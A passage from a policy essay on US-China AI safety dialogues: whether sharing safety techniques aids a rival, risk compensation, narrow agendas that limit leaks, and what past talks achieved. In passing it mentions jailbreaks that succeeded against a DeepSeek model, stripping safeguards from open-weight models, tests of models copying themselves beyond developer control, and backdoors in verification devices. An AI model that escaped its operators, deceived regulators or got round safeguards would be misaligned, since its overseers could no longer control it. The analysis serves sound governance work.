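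Truthfulness is a less obvious case. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be wrong) and honesty. A more accurate model is more capable, but a model can become more honest without knowing anything new. They recommend that researchers measure and report a technique's effects on both safety and general ability. Their example of a technique that improves safety while adding little general ability is anomaly detection, which spots inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before. More accurate image-recognition models are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate.

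A government can decide what is worth sharing by checking how closely scores on a safety test follow general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that if they follow it closely, more capable models will probably do better on the test anyway. China would then get the improvement by building bigger models, and American help would add little. Help would add the most on problems that don't go away as models improve. Techniques for those problems are also less likely to make models much more capable, so sharing them would do more for safety with less risk of making China stronger.

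Measuring a technique's immediate effect on a model can miss what engineers do with the idea later. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly so that developers can check whether it is safe. RAND says that their discoveries have in a few cases inspired new designs that are more efficient but no safer. Such designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as many in China are because of export controls. One likely example is H3, a language-model design published in 2022 by researchers mostly at Stanford University. They tested it on a small exercise based on Anthropic's interpretability research into how models continue patterns from earlier in a text. Nobody could have found this side effect by testing the interpretability method, because the method didn't change any model.

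Tests for dangerous abilities can make a rival's AI stronger more directly. A test of how well a model can break into computer networks contains tasks and a way to score them, and a developer can use both to train a model to do it better.

Safeguards on an open-weight AI model are also easier to remove than a good lock on a warhead. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, treats these models' growing popularity as a sign of the limits of safeguards that developers control. Some Chinese models have also had weak safeguards to begin with. In US government tests of a 2025 DeepSeek model, standard tricks for getting round safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Better refusal training would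 protect Americans who use such a model without modifying it, but would do much less to stop a determined criminal.

Permissive action links were an unusually easy case because the idea was simple, the benefit was clear and the locks did not make a weapon more powerful. An AI technique may have none of these advantages. The Center for American Progress wanted the September dialogue to explore sharing AI research, which would be much more complicated than giving a speech, as McNaughton did.

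### Seatbelts and brakes

Even a safety technique that adds nothing to a model's abilities might make a rival more dangerous. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can help a driver to "drive faster and more dangerously". An army that can't rely on its AI has a reason to keep it away from weapons. If the AI becomes easier to control, commanders may give it more to do, even though it may still be unreliable enough to start a crisis. American policymakers similarly feared that locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness, raising the total risk.

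Economists call this risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built it into a formal model of two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state can act now or wait until it understands the technology better. If it acts, it can choose a more capable version or a safer one. A safety discovery lowers the risk of every version, but it also tempts a state to choose a more dangerous one.

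A simpler example shows how the temptation can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a government can deploy a cautious system with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster or a bold one with a 10% chance. It prefers the bold system but won't accept a risk above 6%, so it picks the cautious one. A foreign expert then explains a technique that halves both risks. The government switches to the bold system, and its risk rises from 1% to 5%. If the technique had removed 95% of the risk from each system, the government would still have switched, but its risk would have fallen to 0.5%.

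Now suppose a second government is so anxious to beat its rival that it was already using the bold system. Halving that system's risk halves the risk this government takes, because it has nothing bolder to switch to. Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model. Greater hostility between competitors never makes the race safer, but it does make a safety discovery more likely to reduce the overall risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which applies similar reasoning to companies, says that competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough but won't always do so.

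The seatbelt objection therefore depends on whether poor safety is holding China back now. Better safety techniques could remove a useful restraint if Chinese commanders are keeping AI out of some weapons because they don't trust it, but would mostly prevent accidents if commanders would use it anyway. Channing Lee found little sign in China's public military doctrine that anyone favours restraint, which suggests there may not be much restraint to lose. But public doctrine is a poor guide to what a commander will do with a system that keeps failing in exercises. Civilian companies are probably easier to predict. A Chinese bank or hospital, like any other, will use a more reliable agent for more tasks.

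### A technique that is 25% safer and 2% more capable

Sheehan accepts that some safety techniques also make models more capable, and he suggests weighing the two effects against each other. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. But the two percentages measure different things, so 25 being larger than 2 doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the risk. To compare them, an official would first have to estimate how much each change would help or harm the United States.

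Let *p* be the yearly chance that a Chinese AI system causes a serious accident that reaches the United States, and *H* the harm to the United States if it does. The technique cuts that chance by a fraction *s*, which is 0.25 in Sheehan's example. It also makes Chinese AI more capable by a fraction *g*, here 0.02. Let *V* be what it would cost the United States each year if Chinese AI became twice as capable, and assume that smaller gains cost proportionately less. Sharing the technique is then worthwhile if

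*s* × *p* × *H* > *g* × *V*

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the harm from China's gain. The numbers below are invented, and the two columns differ only in the chance of an accident.

| | Accident more likely | Accident less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident (*p*) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harm to the United States (*H*) | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Yearly cost if Chinese AI were twice as capable (*V*) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
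| Expected harm avoided each year (*s* × *p* × *H*) | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly cost of China's 2% gain (*g* × *V*) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Worth sharing? | Yes | No |

With these figures, sharing the technique is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8%. An official who puts the chance of an accident at 1% should therefore share it, while a colleague who puts it at 0.5% should keep it secret. No such accident has ever happened, so nobody has the data to say which of them is right. People who are very worried about loss of control will nearly always favour sharing, and those who think it far-fetched will nearly always oppose it, even if they agree about everything else, including China's intentions.

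*V* is almost as uncertain. If it were $500 billion instead of $100 billion, China's 2% gain would cost $10 billion a year and sharing would be a mistake in both columns. The right figure depends on how much a small improvement matters in the race. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, if the technique adds 0.02 to the score of one of two evenly matched states, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53% when decisiveness is 6, and to about 73% when decisiveness is 50. A 2% gain is close to harmless in the first race, but few presidents would give a rival that gain in the second.

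Sheehan's example also leaves out the seatbelt effect. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from each use of Chinese AI by 25%, but China then uses AI 20% more. Total risk falls by only 10%, because 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. In the left-hand column, the expected harm avoided drops from $5 billion to $2 billion, which equals the cost of China's gain. If China uses AI a third more, total risk doesn't fall at all.

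The inequality may also be too pessimistic because it treats any Chinese gain as a loss for the United States. A rival that is further behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Stafford and colleagues find something similar in their model when the competitors are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to neglect safety to have a chance.

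That is a reason, though not a strong one, to think that a slightly stronger China could be slightly safer. Volunteers in an experiment may behave differently from people running a country, and in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close race can push the leading side to cut its own precautions. An official could reasonably ignore this effect, but shouldn't assume that keeping China behind is automatically the safe choice.

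The calculation also leaves out what the United States might get in return. Kennedy's officials described the locks without expecting Moscow to offer a better one. Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs in AI testing and safety may just as well come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with far less computing power. If so, a government that refuses all technical exchange would protect its own techniques but miss some it needs.

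### Whether China would find the techniques anyway

Defenders reply to much of this by saying that China has very good AI researchers who will discover the same techniques sooner or later, so keeping a technique secret would only delay them. RAND partly agrees but answers that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

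Recent evidence supports the premise that China can make progress by itself. The research group Concordia AI found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column carried by Jewish World Review. Chinese companies have also started to do more. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page document about its Hy4 model that included outside tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control were already present and measurable.

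This change is recent and started from a low base. According to an analysis Thorbecke cites, developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. A published report doesn't show that the model is safe, either. China can clearly find and test safety techniques, but it is less clear how quickly its companies will adopt them.

The reply is weaker than it looks, though, because it reduces the benefit of sharing along with the cost. Suppose Chinese researchers would discover a technique in eight months without help. If the Americans explain it now, the result is eight months of safer Chinese models and eight months of slightly more capable ones, after which China is where it would have been anyway. The benefit and the cost shrink in the same proportion, so a technique that was not worth sharing is still not worth sharing.

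The answer changes only if one of the effects lasts longer than the eight months. RAND's point about a lead of months amounts to a claim that the harm from sharing could last. If AI speeds up AI research, a country that gets an efficient new design eight months early might use it to make later discoveries sooner too. But an accident can also have permanent effects, particularly if it leads to a worldwide loss of control. The faster AI improves, the more likely it is that a dangerous system will appear during those eight months, before Chinese engineers have found the technique that would have contained it. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for both secrecy and sharing, but RAND mentions only how it strengthens the case for secrecy.

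This problem mostly disappears when a technique has almost no capability externality (*g* close to zero), because China then has little to gain from getting it early. The main remaining worry is the seatbelt effect. Human-feedback training has a very large capability externality, but American companies described it in public papers in 2022, which Chinese developers could read. A ban on discussing safety techniques with Chinese officials would do little to protect anything already published. To keep the next such technique from China for even eight months, American laboratories would have to leave it unpublished, which would also keep it from other American laboratories.

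## Keeping exchanges narrow to limit leakage

American and Chinese experts can also meet without explaining any technique that isn't already public. Many defenders answer the charge about leaked secrets by proposing to limit exchanges to subjects that experts can usefully discuss without revealing them. Guest and Williams set out a detailed version of this proposal in May 2024, as advice for Track II dialogues.

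### Two kinds of leak

Guest and Williams separate proliferation, where a rival learns how to build more dangerous AI, from unintended capabilities disclosure, where it learns only how strong a country's AI already is. A Chinese engineer who learns a training method can soon use it at work. Learning only that an American model can hack into power stations wouldn't help the engineer build a similar model, though the Chinese government would still want that information.

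Proliferation could happen at a meeting if someone goes beyond the published papers in explaining a safety method that also makes models more useful. An American might describe how her company chooses the people who rate its model's answers and how it throws out careless ratings. Her Chinese colleagues could then train better models of every kind, including military ones. Guest and Williams also expect proliferation to cause more accidents, because developers may be tempted to cut corners when the gap between them narrows, and because each additional organisation that can build a powerful model might be careless.

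Exchanges can leak information in two ways. A participant may reveal something on purpose, believing that openness builds trust, or the subject may be hard to discuss without giving something away, as when people compare which areas of research their companies fund. A disclosure counts as a leak only if the government concerned would have objected to it. It would not be a leak, for example, if Washington decided to tell Beijing how capable a model is, perhaps as part of an arms control agreement.

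The harm from disclosure is easy to underestimate because no technology changes hands. A country that learns its rival has excellent AI for cyber defence can put more money into attack, or compete in another area. If it learns that the AI in its rival's critical infrastructure is unreliable, it knows what to target. Guest and Williams add that uncertainty about a rival's forces can make a government cautious, so removing that uncertainty may encourage bolder hostile acts.

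Even a description of good safety practice can reveal information about a model's capabilities. If a company mentions that it has started testing whether its models can design pathogens, listeners may conclude that the models are close to being able to. They may draw similar conclusions when a company suddenly tightens its security, or when a delegation keeps returning to one danger.

Agreeing on an agenda in advance reduces how much a delegation reveals by bringing up a subject. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 20% chance that an American laboratory has a model able to design a dangerous pathogen. They think a delegation that knew of such a model would bring up pathogens unprompted 90% of the time, and any other delegation 45% of the time. If the Americans bring them up, the analysts' estimate rises to 33%. But if the two sides had put pathogens on the agenda months earlier, the Americans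 would discuss them whether or not they knew of such a model, and the estimate would stay at 20%. The organisers could also take the agenda from a public document, such as the International AI Safety Report, so that even the choice of agenda items reveals little.

### Subjects that need few secrets

Guest and Williams recommend subjects that people can discuss using public information. Several concern governance, meaning what companies, national regulators and international bodies should do about AI risks. For example, participants could compare practical lessons from outside audits or discuss whether a country should have one AI regulator or several. They could also agree on red lines, meaning things no developer should do or no AI system should be able to do.

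The two countries could also discuss how to keep dangerous AI away from everybody else. Guest and Williams would let researchers talk about when to hold back a risky paper, because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone get round it. They would exclude details of how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because a thief could use that information.

The list also includes some technical subjects. One is multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. Guest and Williams cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which interactions between fairly simple trading programs caused harm in financial markets. Because the research is about how systems affect each other, it is unlikely to make any one of them much more capable. American and Chinese systems may also interact in the same market, and neither country can fix the resulting problems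 alone. Another subject is power aversion, which means keeping a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to acquire. A power-averse system might be less capable at some tasks, so a rival would gain little by copying the technique. On either subject, though, an engineer's detailed explanation could reveal something about the system they have been working on.

Guest and Williams divide the dangerous abilities that models are tested for into offensive ones, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon, and evasive ones, such as copying oneself to a server the developer doesn't control. Testers often use clever prompts or extra training to bring out the ability they are looking for. Explaining how to bring out bioweapons knowledge would plainly be a bad idea. Guest and Williams consider tests of evasion safer to share, because it is harder to see how a country could attack another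 with a model that escapes its own operators.

They admit an exception to this argument. METR, an American group that evaluates AI, has developed ways to test whether a model can survive and copy itself without help, and the same methods might help people build better AI agents. Since 2024, agents that work for hours without supervision have become a commercial product, so the exception now covers more of the field.

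RAND suggests avoiding most technical matters and instead discussing risk-management procedures, red lines, incident reporting and the experience of running a safety institute. The Americans might learn something too, since all three of China's AI regulations in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to design it. RAND concedes that even these talks could have the seatbelt effect and make China more willing to use AI in dangerous settings, but they should at least avoid revealing the most sensitive technical details.

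### How to look, and what was found

Knight and Singer would allow more technical discussion. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), they propose that the two countries share their methods for finding risks but not their findings. Experts could discuss how to organise a red team, how to use one AI model to test another, or how to run a laboratory study that measures whether AI helps a novice make a dangerous compound. They could also agree on harmless experiments to use in place of dangerous ones. They would not share the prompts that made a model misbehave, or the biology needed to judge its answers.

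Knight and Singer make a similar distinction among safeguards. They would allow discussion of tools that work outside the model, such as filters on what it reads and writes or limits on what an agent may do. They would exclude methods that require access to a model's inner workings, because these might reveal how a company built the model.

The rule is hard to apply because some of the most valuable secrets are about how to test a model. A prompt that brings out a hidden ability is part of a testing method, but it can also improve the model's ordinary work. Knight and Singer recognize this and exclude specific tactics, which leaves the design of tests. A delegation would therefore need someone who can tell test design from tactics. According to Asia Society, neither government had a body in June 2026 that combined skill in testing models with authority over national security, so it isn't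 obvious who that person would be.

The rule also doesn't fit an incident channel, which exists to report what has happened. A government that described only its general approach to finding escaped agents would not help an engineer at a damaged port.

Knight and Singer offer a precedent from biology. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. After an international outcry, China punished He, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes, and set up a national committee on scientific ethics. Other countries helped to change Chinese rules without teaching Chinese scientists anything new about gene editing. But the pressure followed a scandal that embarrassed Beijing, and Knight and Singer claim only that many of the rules match Western ones "on paper". The case shows that countries can bring their rules closer together without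 sharing secrets, but it is little evidence of whether a quiet technical dialogue would have done the same.

### Four risks in four areas

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety research more systematically, asking whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. They gave the following ratings.

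| Area | Advances the frontier | Favours the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

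Protocols, meaning written procedures and agreed good practice, do best because writing them mostly means organising existing knowledge. They still carry a different risk, as governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have done this in telecommunications, but they consider such misuse the exception.

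Verification research suits narrow exchanges because it confirms a claim somebody has already made, so the parties can agree in advance which facts they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so it is a better example of the technique than of a lasting agreement. Americans and Soviets also developed verification methods together. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

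Working on verification still has risks. An engineer who helps design a device for checking chips may need to know a lot about them. One side could also hide a backdoor in the device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing that second risk by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, though they note that some backdoors would be much harder to spot than others.

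Infrastructure means shared tools and equipment, from testing software to computers. It is risky because it has many uses. A computer that runs safety experiments, for example, can run almost anything else. Evaluations are risky mainly because of what testers need to know. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found greatly improved performance on many tasks. Companies later built this instruction into some of their products. A tester who had discovered such a trick before it was public could have given a rival a real advantage by explaining it.

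The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues didn't count leaks from past exchanges or give numbers for "minimal" or "moderate". Nothing in the table is rated higher than moderate, so the ranking depends on fairly small differences. The areas are also broad. Infrastructure, for example, includes general testing software such as the British government AI institute's Inspect, which probably exposes nothing sensitive, and verification includes devices built into chips, which might expose a lot.

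This breadth may explain why Bucknall and colleagues seem to disagree with Guest and Williams about evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint research, sometimes with access to each other's models, and their most worrying examples involve weapons and hacking. Guest and Williams recommend only conversations about evasion. An organiser choosing between two subjects will learn more from the form and specific topic of each exchange than from the label "evaluations".

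### Looking for common ground

Talks on a subject that is safe to discuss can still fail if the two sides understand it differently. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. They left out international declarations to see what each country says at home.

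Bilingual researchers labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance each one discussed. Two authors then separately graded how far the two countries agreed in each case, and settled disagreements by discussion. Overlap was "strong" where most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" where there were also important differences, and "weak" where most of the evidence pointed to different views. The researchers didn't calculate how often the people labelling passages agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether another team would have got the same results.

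The two countries' views on risks overlapped most on unreliable systems and users who know too little about the AI they are dealing with. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak on privacy. Both countries also favored consulting a wide range of people and using AI to improve safety.

The details are less encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to discuss loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or escape oversight, but much more in the American ones. One draft of a Chinese standard mentioned that AI might help make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted this. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified the topic under "content security", together with gambling and pornography.

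These findings describe early 2024, and both countries' AI policies have changed since. China's safety frameworks now discuss loss of control much more plainly. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that the subjects two countries agree on may not be the ones most worth discussing.

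Siddiqui and colleagues suggest different forums for different subjects. Governments would discuss tests related to national security and ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would deal with the reliability of commercial products, and companies with labels for AI-generated media. Unofficial dialogues could take up newer ideas, such as registering the largest models. Although Siddiqui and colleagues don't make this argument, the division would also help to prevent leaks, because an expert on product standards who has never seen a secret American model can't reveal what it does.

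### Five items on an agenda

The next table rates five possible items for an official meeting on each of the four risks. The ratings are rough and follow the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues, who rated only whole areas, not these items.

| Item | Advances the frontier | Favours the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format for incident reports | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal while the form is blank | Minimal | Discuss |
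| Method for attesting compute use | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Discuss, using public designs |
| Cyber-capability test with prompting techniques | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate or higher | Minimal if nobody shares a model | Discuss only how to run such tests |
| Shared computing cluster | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Leave out |
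| List of red lines | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal if the lines are general | Minimal | Discuss |

The incident format is the easiest to keep narrow because a blank form, like the one in the invented port incident, reveals almost nothing. Completed forms may give away a lot, but officials can wait until a real incident happens to decide what to write in them.

A method for attesting compute use would let a developer prove that it used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. Knowing how to prove this doesn't help anyone train a better model. Engineers developing the method should work with published chip designs and open code, and should not discuss the security of actual data centres. If the two countries later wanted to deploy the method, they would face the usual problem that better monitoring exposes more secrets.

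Suppose the cyber test consists of 40 hacking tasks, and an American model completes 12 of them when a tester simply asks and 26 when the tester uses better prompts. Sharing the tasks or the prompts would be proliferation, because a Chinese developer could train on the tasks and the prompts might improve a Chinese model immediately. Sharing the score of 26 would be capabilities disclosure. The Americans can leave out all three and still discuss how many attempts a tester should allow, who should check the results, and how long to keep trying new prompts before concluding that a model can't do something. Discussing how long to keep trying is useful for safety, since a tester who had stopped at the first result would have missed more than half of the tasks the model could complete.

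The idea of a shared cluster fails because the same chips could train a hacking model overnight, and each side would have to worry about what the other had installed. Bucknall and colleagues point out, however, that misuse would be easier to notice on a shared machine than on a private one. It would also be strange for the United States to pay for advanced chips that Chinese engineers could use while keeping its export controls.

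Discussing red lines seems harmless because scientists from both countries have already published some. The red lines in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing covered systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that deceive regulators. A very specific red line would be riskier. If the Americans insisted on banning models that could complete a particular kind of attack in under an hour, the Chinese might suspect that an American model was already close to that threshold.

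### Concordia AI at OpenAI

A visit in October 2026 is an example of a fairly narrow exchange. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, sent a delegation to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

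Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and a possible international effort to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

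On this account, most of the information went from China to America. Much of it may already have been public, though that is a guess. Concordia publishes a newsletter, AI Safety in China, that covers new regulations and company practices, and in July it launched the second version of an online platform that tracks risks from frontier models. Its staff could have given a useful briefing from that material alone.

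The account omits what OpenAI's employees told their visitors. It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI vetted the agenda, whether unreleased models came up, or whether Concordia later described the meetings to Chinese officials. Questions can also reveal information. A researcher who asks whether China would slow down may be worried about something in the laboratory, but this question revealed little because more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already raised the idea of slowing down publicly in July.

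A critic might add that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The law applies to Chinese participants in every exchange, and there is no public evidence that it played a part in this one. The law is still a good reason for an American host to assume that the Chinese government could learn anything said to a Chinese visitor.

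Some Chinese companies seem to be cautious too. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several declined to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip. The companies may have had political reasons for refusing, but they also had an ordinary reason to avoid questions from people who advise a rival government.

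### What an agenda can't control

Guest and Williams considered only leaks caused by the subjects on an agenda. They expressly excluded the risk that attending a meeting makes people easier to spy on, and said they would welcome research on it. This is a large omission, because a spy may care little about the official discussion. A participant brings a phone and perhaps a laptop, meets people who now know what she works on, and may later get a friendly email with a malicious attachment. Discussing anomaly detection instead of bioweapons doesn't reduce these risks. Participants can bring empty devices and get a security briefing before they leave, but no public study shows how well such precautions work for AI dialogues.

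Bucknall and colleagues describe how universities in many countries ask academics to look into a foreign partner's military links and consult lists of sanctioned people and controlled goods. These checks mostly concern who the partner is and the broad field of the work, so they don't help a researcher decide whether a particular testing method is too sensitive to explain.

People also talk during breaks. An agenda has the least effect on someone who deliberately reveals a secret to build trust, which is more likely to happen over dinner than in front of a note-taker. Organisers can't simply ban private conversation, because frank talk is one of the main reasons for holding unofficial dialogues. They could invite fewer people with access to secrets, but those people are often the ones who understand the newest problems. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards, mainly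 to catch exaggerated impressions of what the other side can do. A debriefing could also reveal that somebody had said too much, but only after the other side had heard it.

A more basic objection is that the safest subjects may be the least useful. Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as low-risk largely because everyone already knows what goes into them. An exchange that contains nothing new can't leak anything, but it doesn't teach anyone anything either. Guest and Williams accept part of this. They say several of their subjects would be more productive if participants could describe dangers they had seen in unreleased models, but that this would make leaks more likely.

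The objection is strong against meetings meant to teach, but weaker against those meant to reach agreement. For example, everyone knows that an incident report should include the time, but American and Chinese officials using a common form still need to agree whether to enter Washington or Beijing time. Agreeing on red lines and definitions can be useful for the same reason.

Keeping talks narrow also limits what American intelligence can learn. The former officials whom Chow interviewed wanted talks partly to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. If the Chinese delegation follows Guest and Williams's advice as carefully as the American one, it will avoid revealing either. Defenders therefore can't promise that a narrow agenda will both protect American secrets and reveal Chinese ones, unless the Chinese delegation is less careful.

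Joint testing would probably teach both sides more, but it is difficult even between companies in the same country. In September, *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies had managed a similar exercise in 2025, so it is possible, but both are based in San Francisco. An American and a Chinese laboratory would have the same commercial worries, and both governments would be suspicious too.

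Defenders can fairly reply that critics should compare what a meeting might leak with what would leak anyway. Chinese engineers read American papers and often help to write them. American companies also use Chinese technology. Maxwell notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service and that the coding company Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Razdan reported that, when Chinese companies turned away the congressional advisers, American officials were accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. Whether or not that is true, a developer can put thousands of questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers. An afternoon's discussion of incident forms would add very little to what companies already learn from each other in these ways.

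The comparison works only for information that is already available. It doesn't cover an unpublished method or the abilities of an unreleased model, which Chinese engineers can't find in a paper or get by questioning a public chatbot. American laboratories have kept some of their strongest models from the public, so their employees may know much more than outsiders can find out. The employees who know most about those models would be valuable participants in a technical dialogue, but they could also do the most damage with a careless answer.

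## Whether talks bring results or only delay, status and bargaining chips

Talks can fail to achieve anything even if no information leaks. Critics go further and say talks do harm, because Beijing can use them to delay American decisions, gain status or bargain for chips. How serious these charges are depends partly on what the talks have produced so far.

A dialogue has clearly succeeded if it leads a government or laboratory to change what it does. It has also achieved something if the two sides set up a working communication channel, reach an agreement, or learn something useful about each other. An agreement is the easiest result to see, but it achieves little if both sides would have behaved the same way without it. New knowledge is probably the most common result and the hardest to check, because officials rarely publish what they learn about a rival.

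### The record so far

There is no clear public evidence that any of the best-known contacts on AI led a government or a laboratory to change its practices. The table therefore shows only what the participants agreed and whether they kept meeting.

| Contact | What the participants agreed | Whether contact continued |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing announced on AI risks | No official round for the next 28 months |
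| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No known follow-up under Biden |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | An incident channel and another exchange in the autumn | Exchange unconfirmed as of 5 December |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Joint statements by scientists | Yes |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | A shared glossary of AI terms | Yes |

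The unofficial dialogues have lasted longer than the official ones, but nobody in them can commit a government to anything.

Beijing may have been happier with the Geneva talks than Washington was. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side, with support from the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries. China seems to have seen the dialogue partly as a "cooperation pillar" that would help steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did. If so, holding the meeting already gave Beijing much of what it wanted.

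The nuclear statement is the clearest agreement. Official talks probably helped produce it, since Kimmel mentions a 2024 working group on nuclear command and control. But the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and nobody has shown that China planned anything different. McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts it is a model for harder agreements, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

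Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting seems to contradict McGuire, since it covers military decisions in general. But according to AsiaOne, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Either army seems unlikely to want to start a major operation any other way, so this promise may be as small a concession as the nuclear one.

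Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress listed the results it wanted: an "AI red phone", a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control. The governments announced a channel and a rough date for more talks. Two months later they had still not defined what counts as an incident, and neither has announced a commitment to publish research.

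CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from getting worse. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment like Sheehan, argued that the two governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

### What the unofficial dialogues have produced

Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The count shows how much the two sides are talking, but not whether the talks do any good.

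The most prominent talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, each of which ended with a statement. The scientists recommended red lines in Beijing, called AI safety a "global public good" in Venice, and addressed the risk of AI systems whose goals differ from their developers' intentions in Shanghai. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

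These statements show that eminent scientists from both countries can agree on a text about extreme risks, but they are weaker evidence of influence. The organisers choose whom to invite, and scientists who think the subject is nonsense are unlikely to come.

Other dialogues have produced more practical documents. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and interpreters at official meetings could use it right away. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had Chinese contributors, lists research that scientists think the world needs, including ways to assess the risk of losing control of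 AI. The list would count as a result if it led laboratories to do research they wouldn't otherwise have done.

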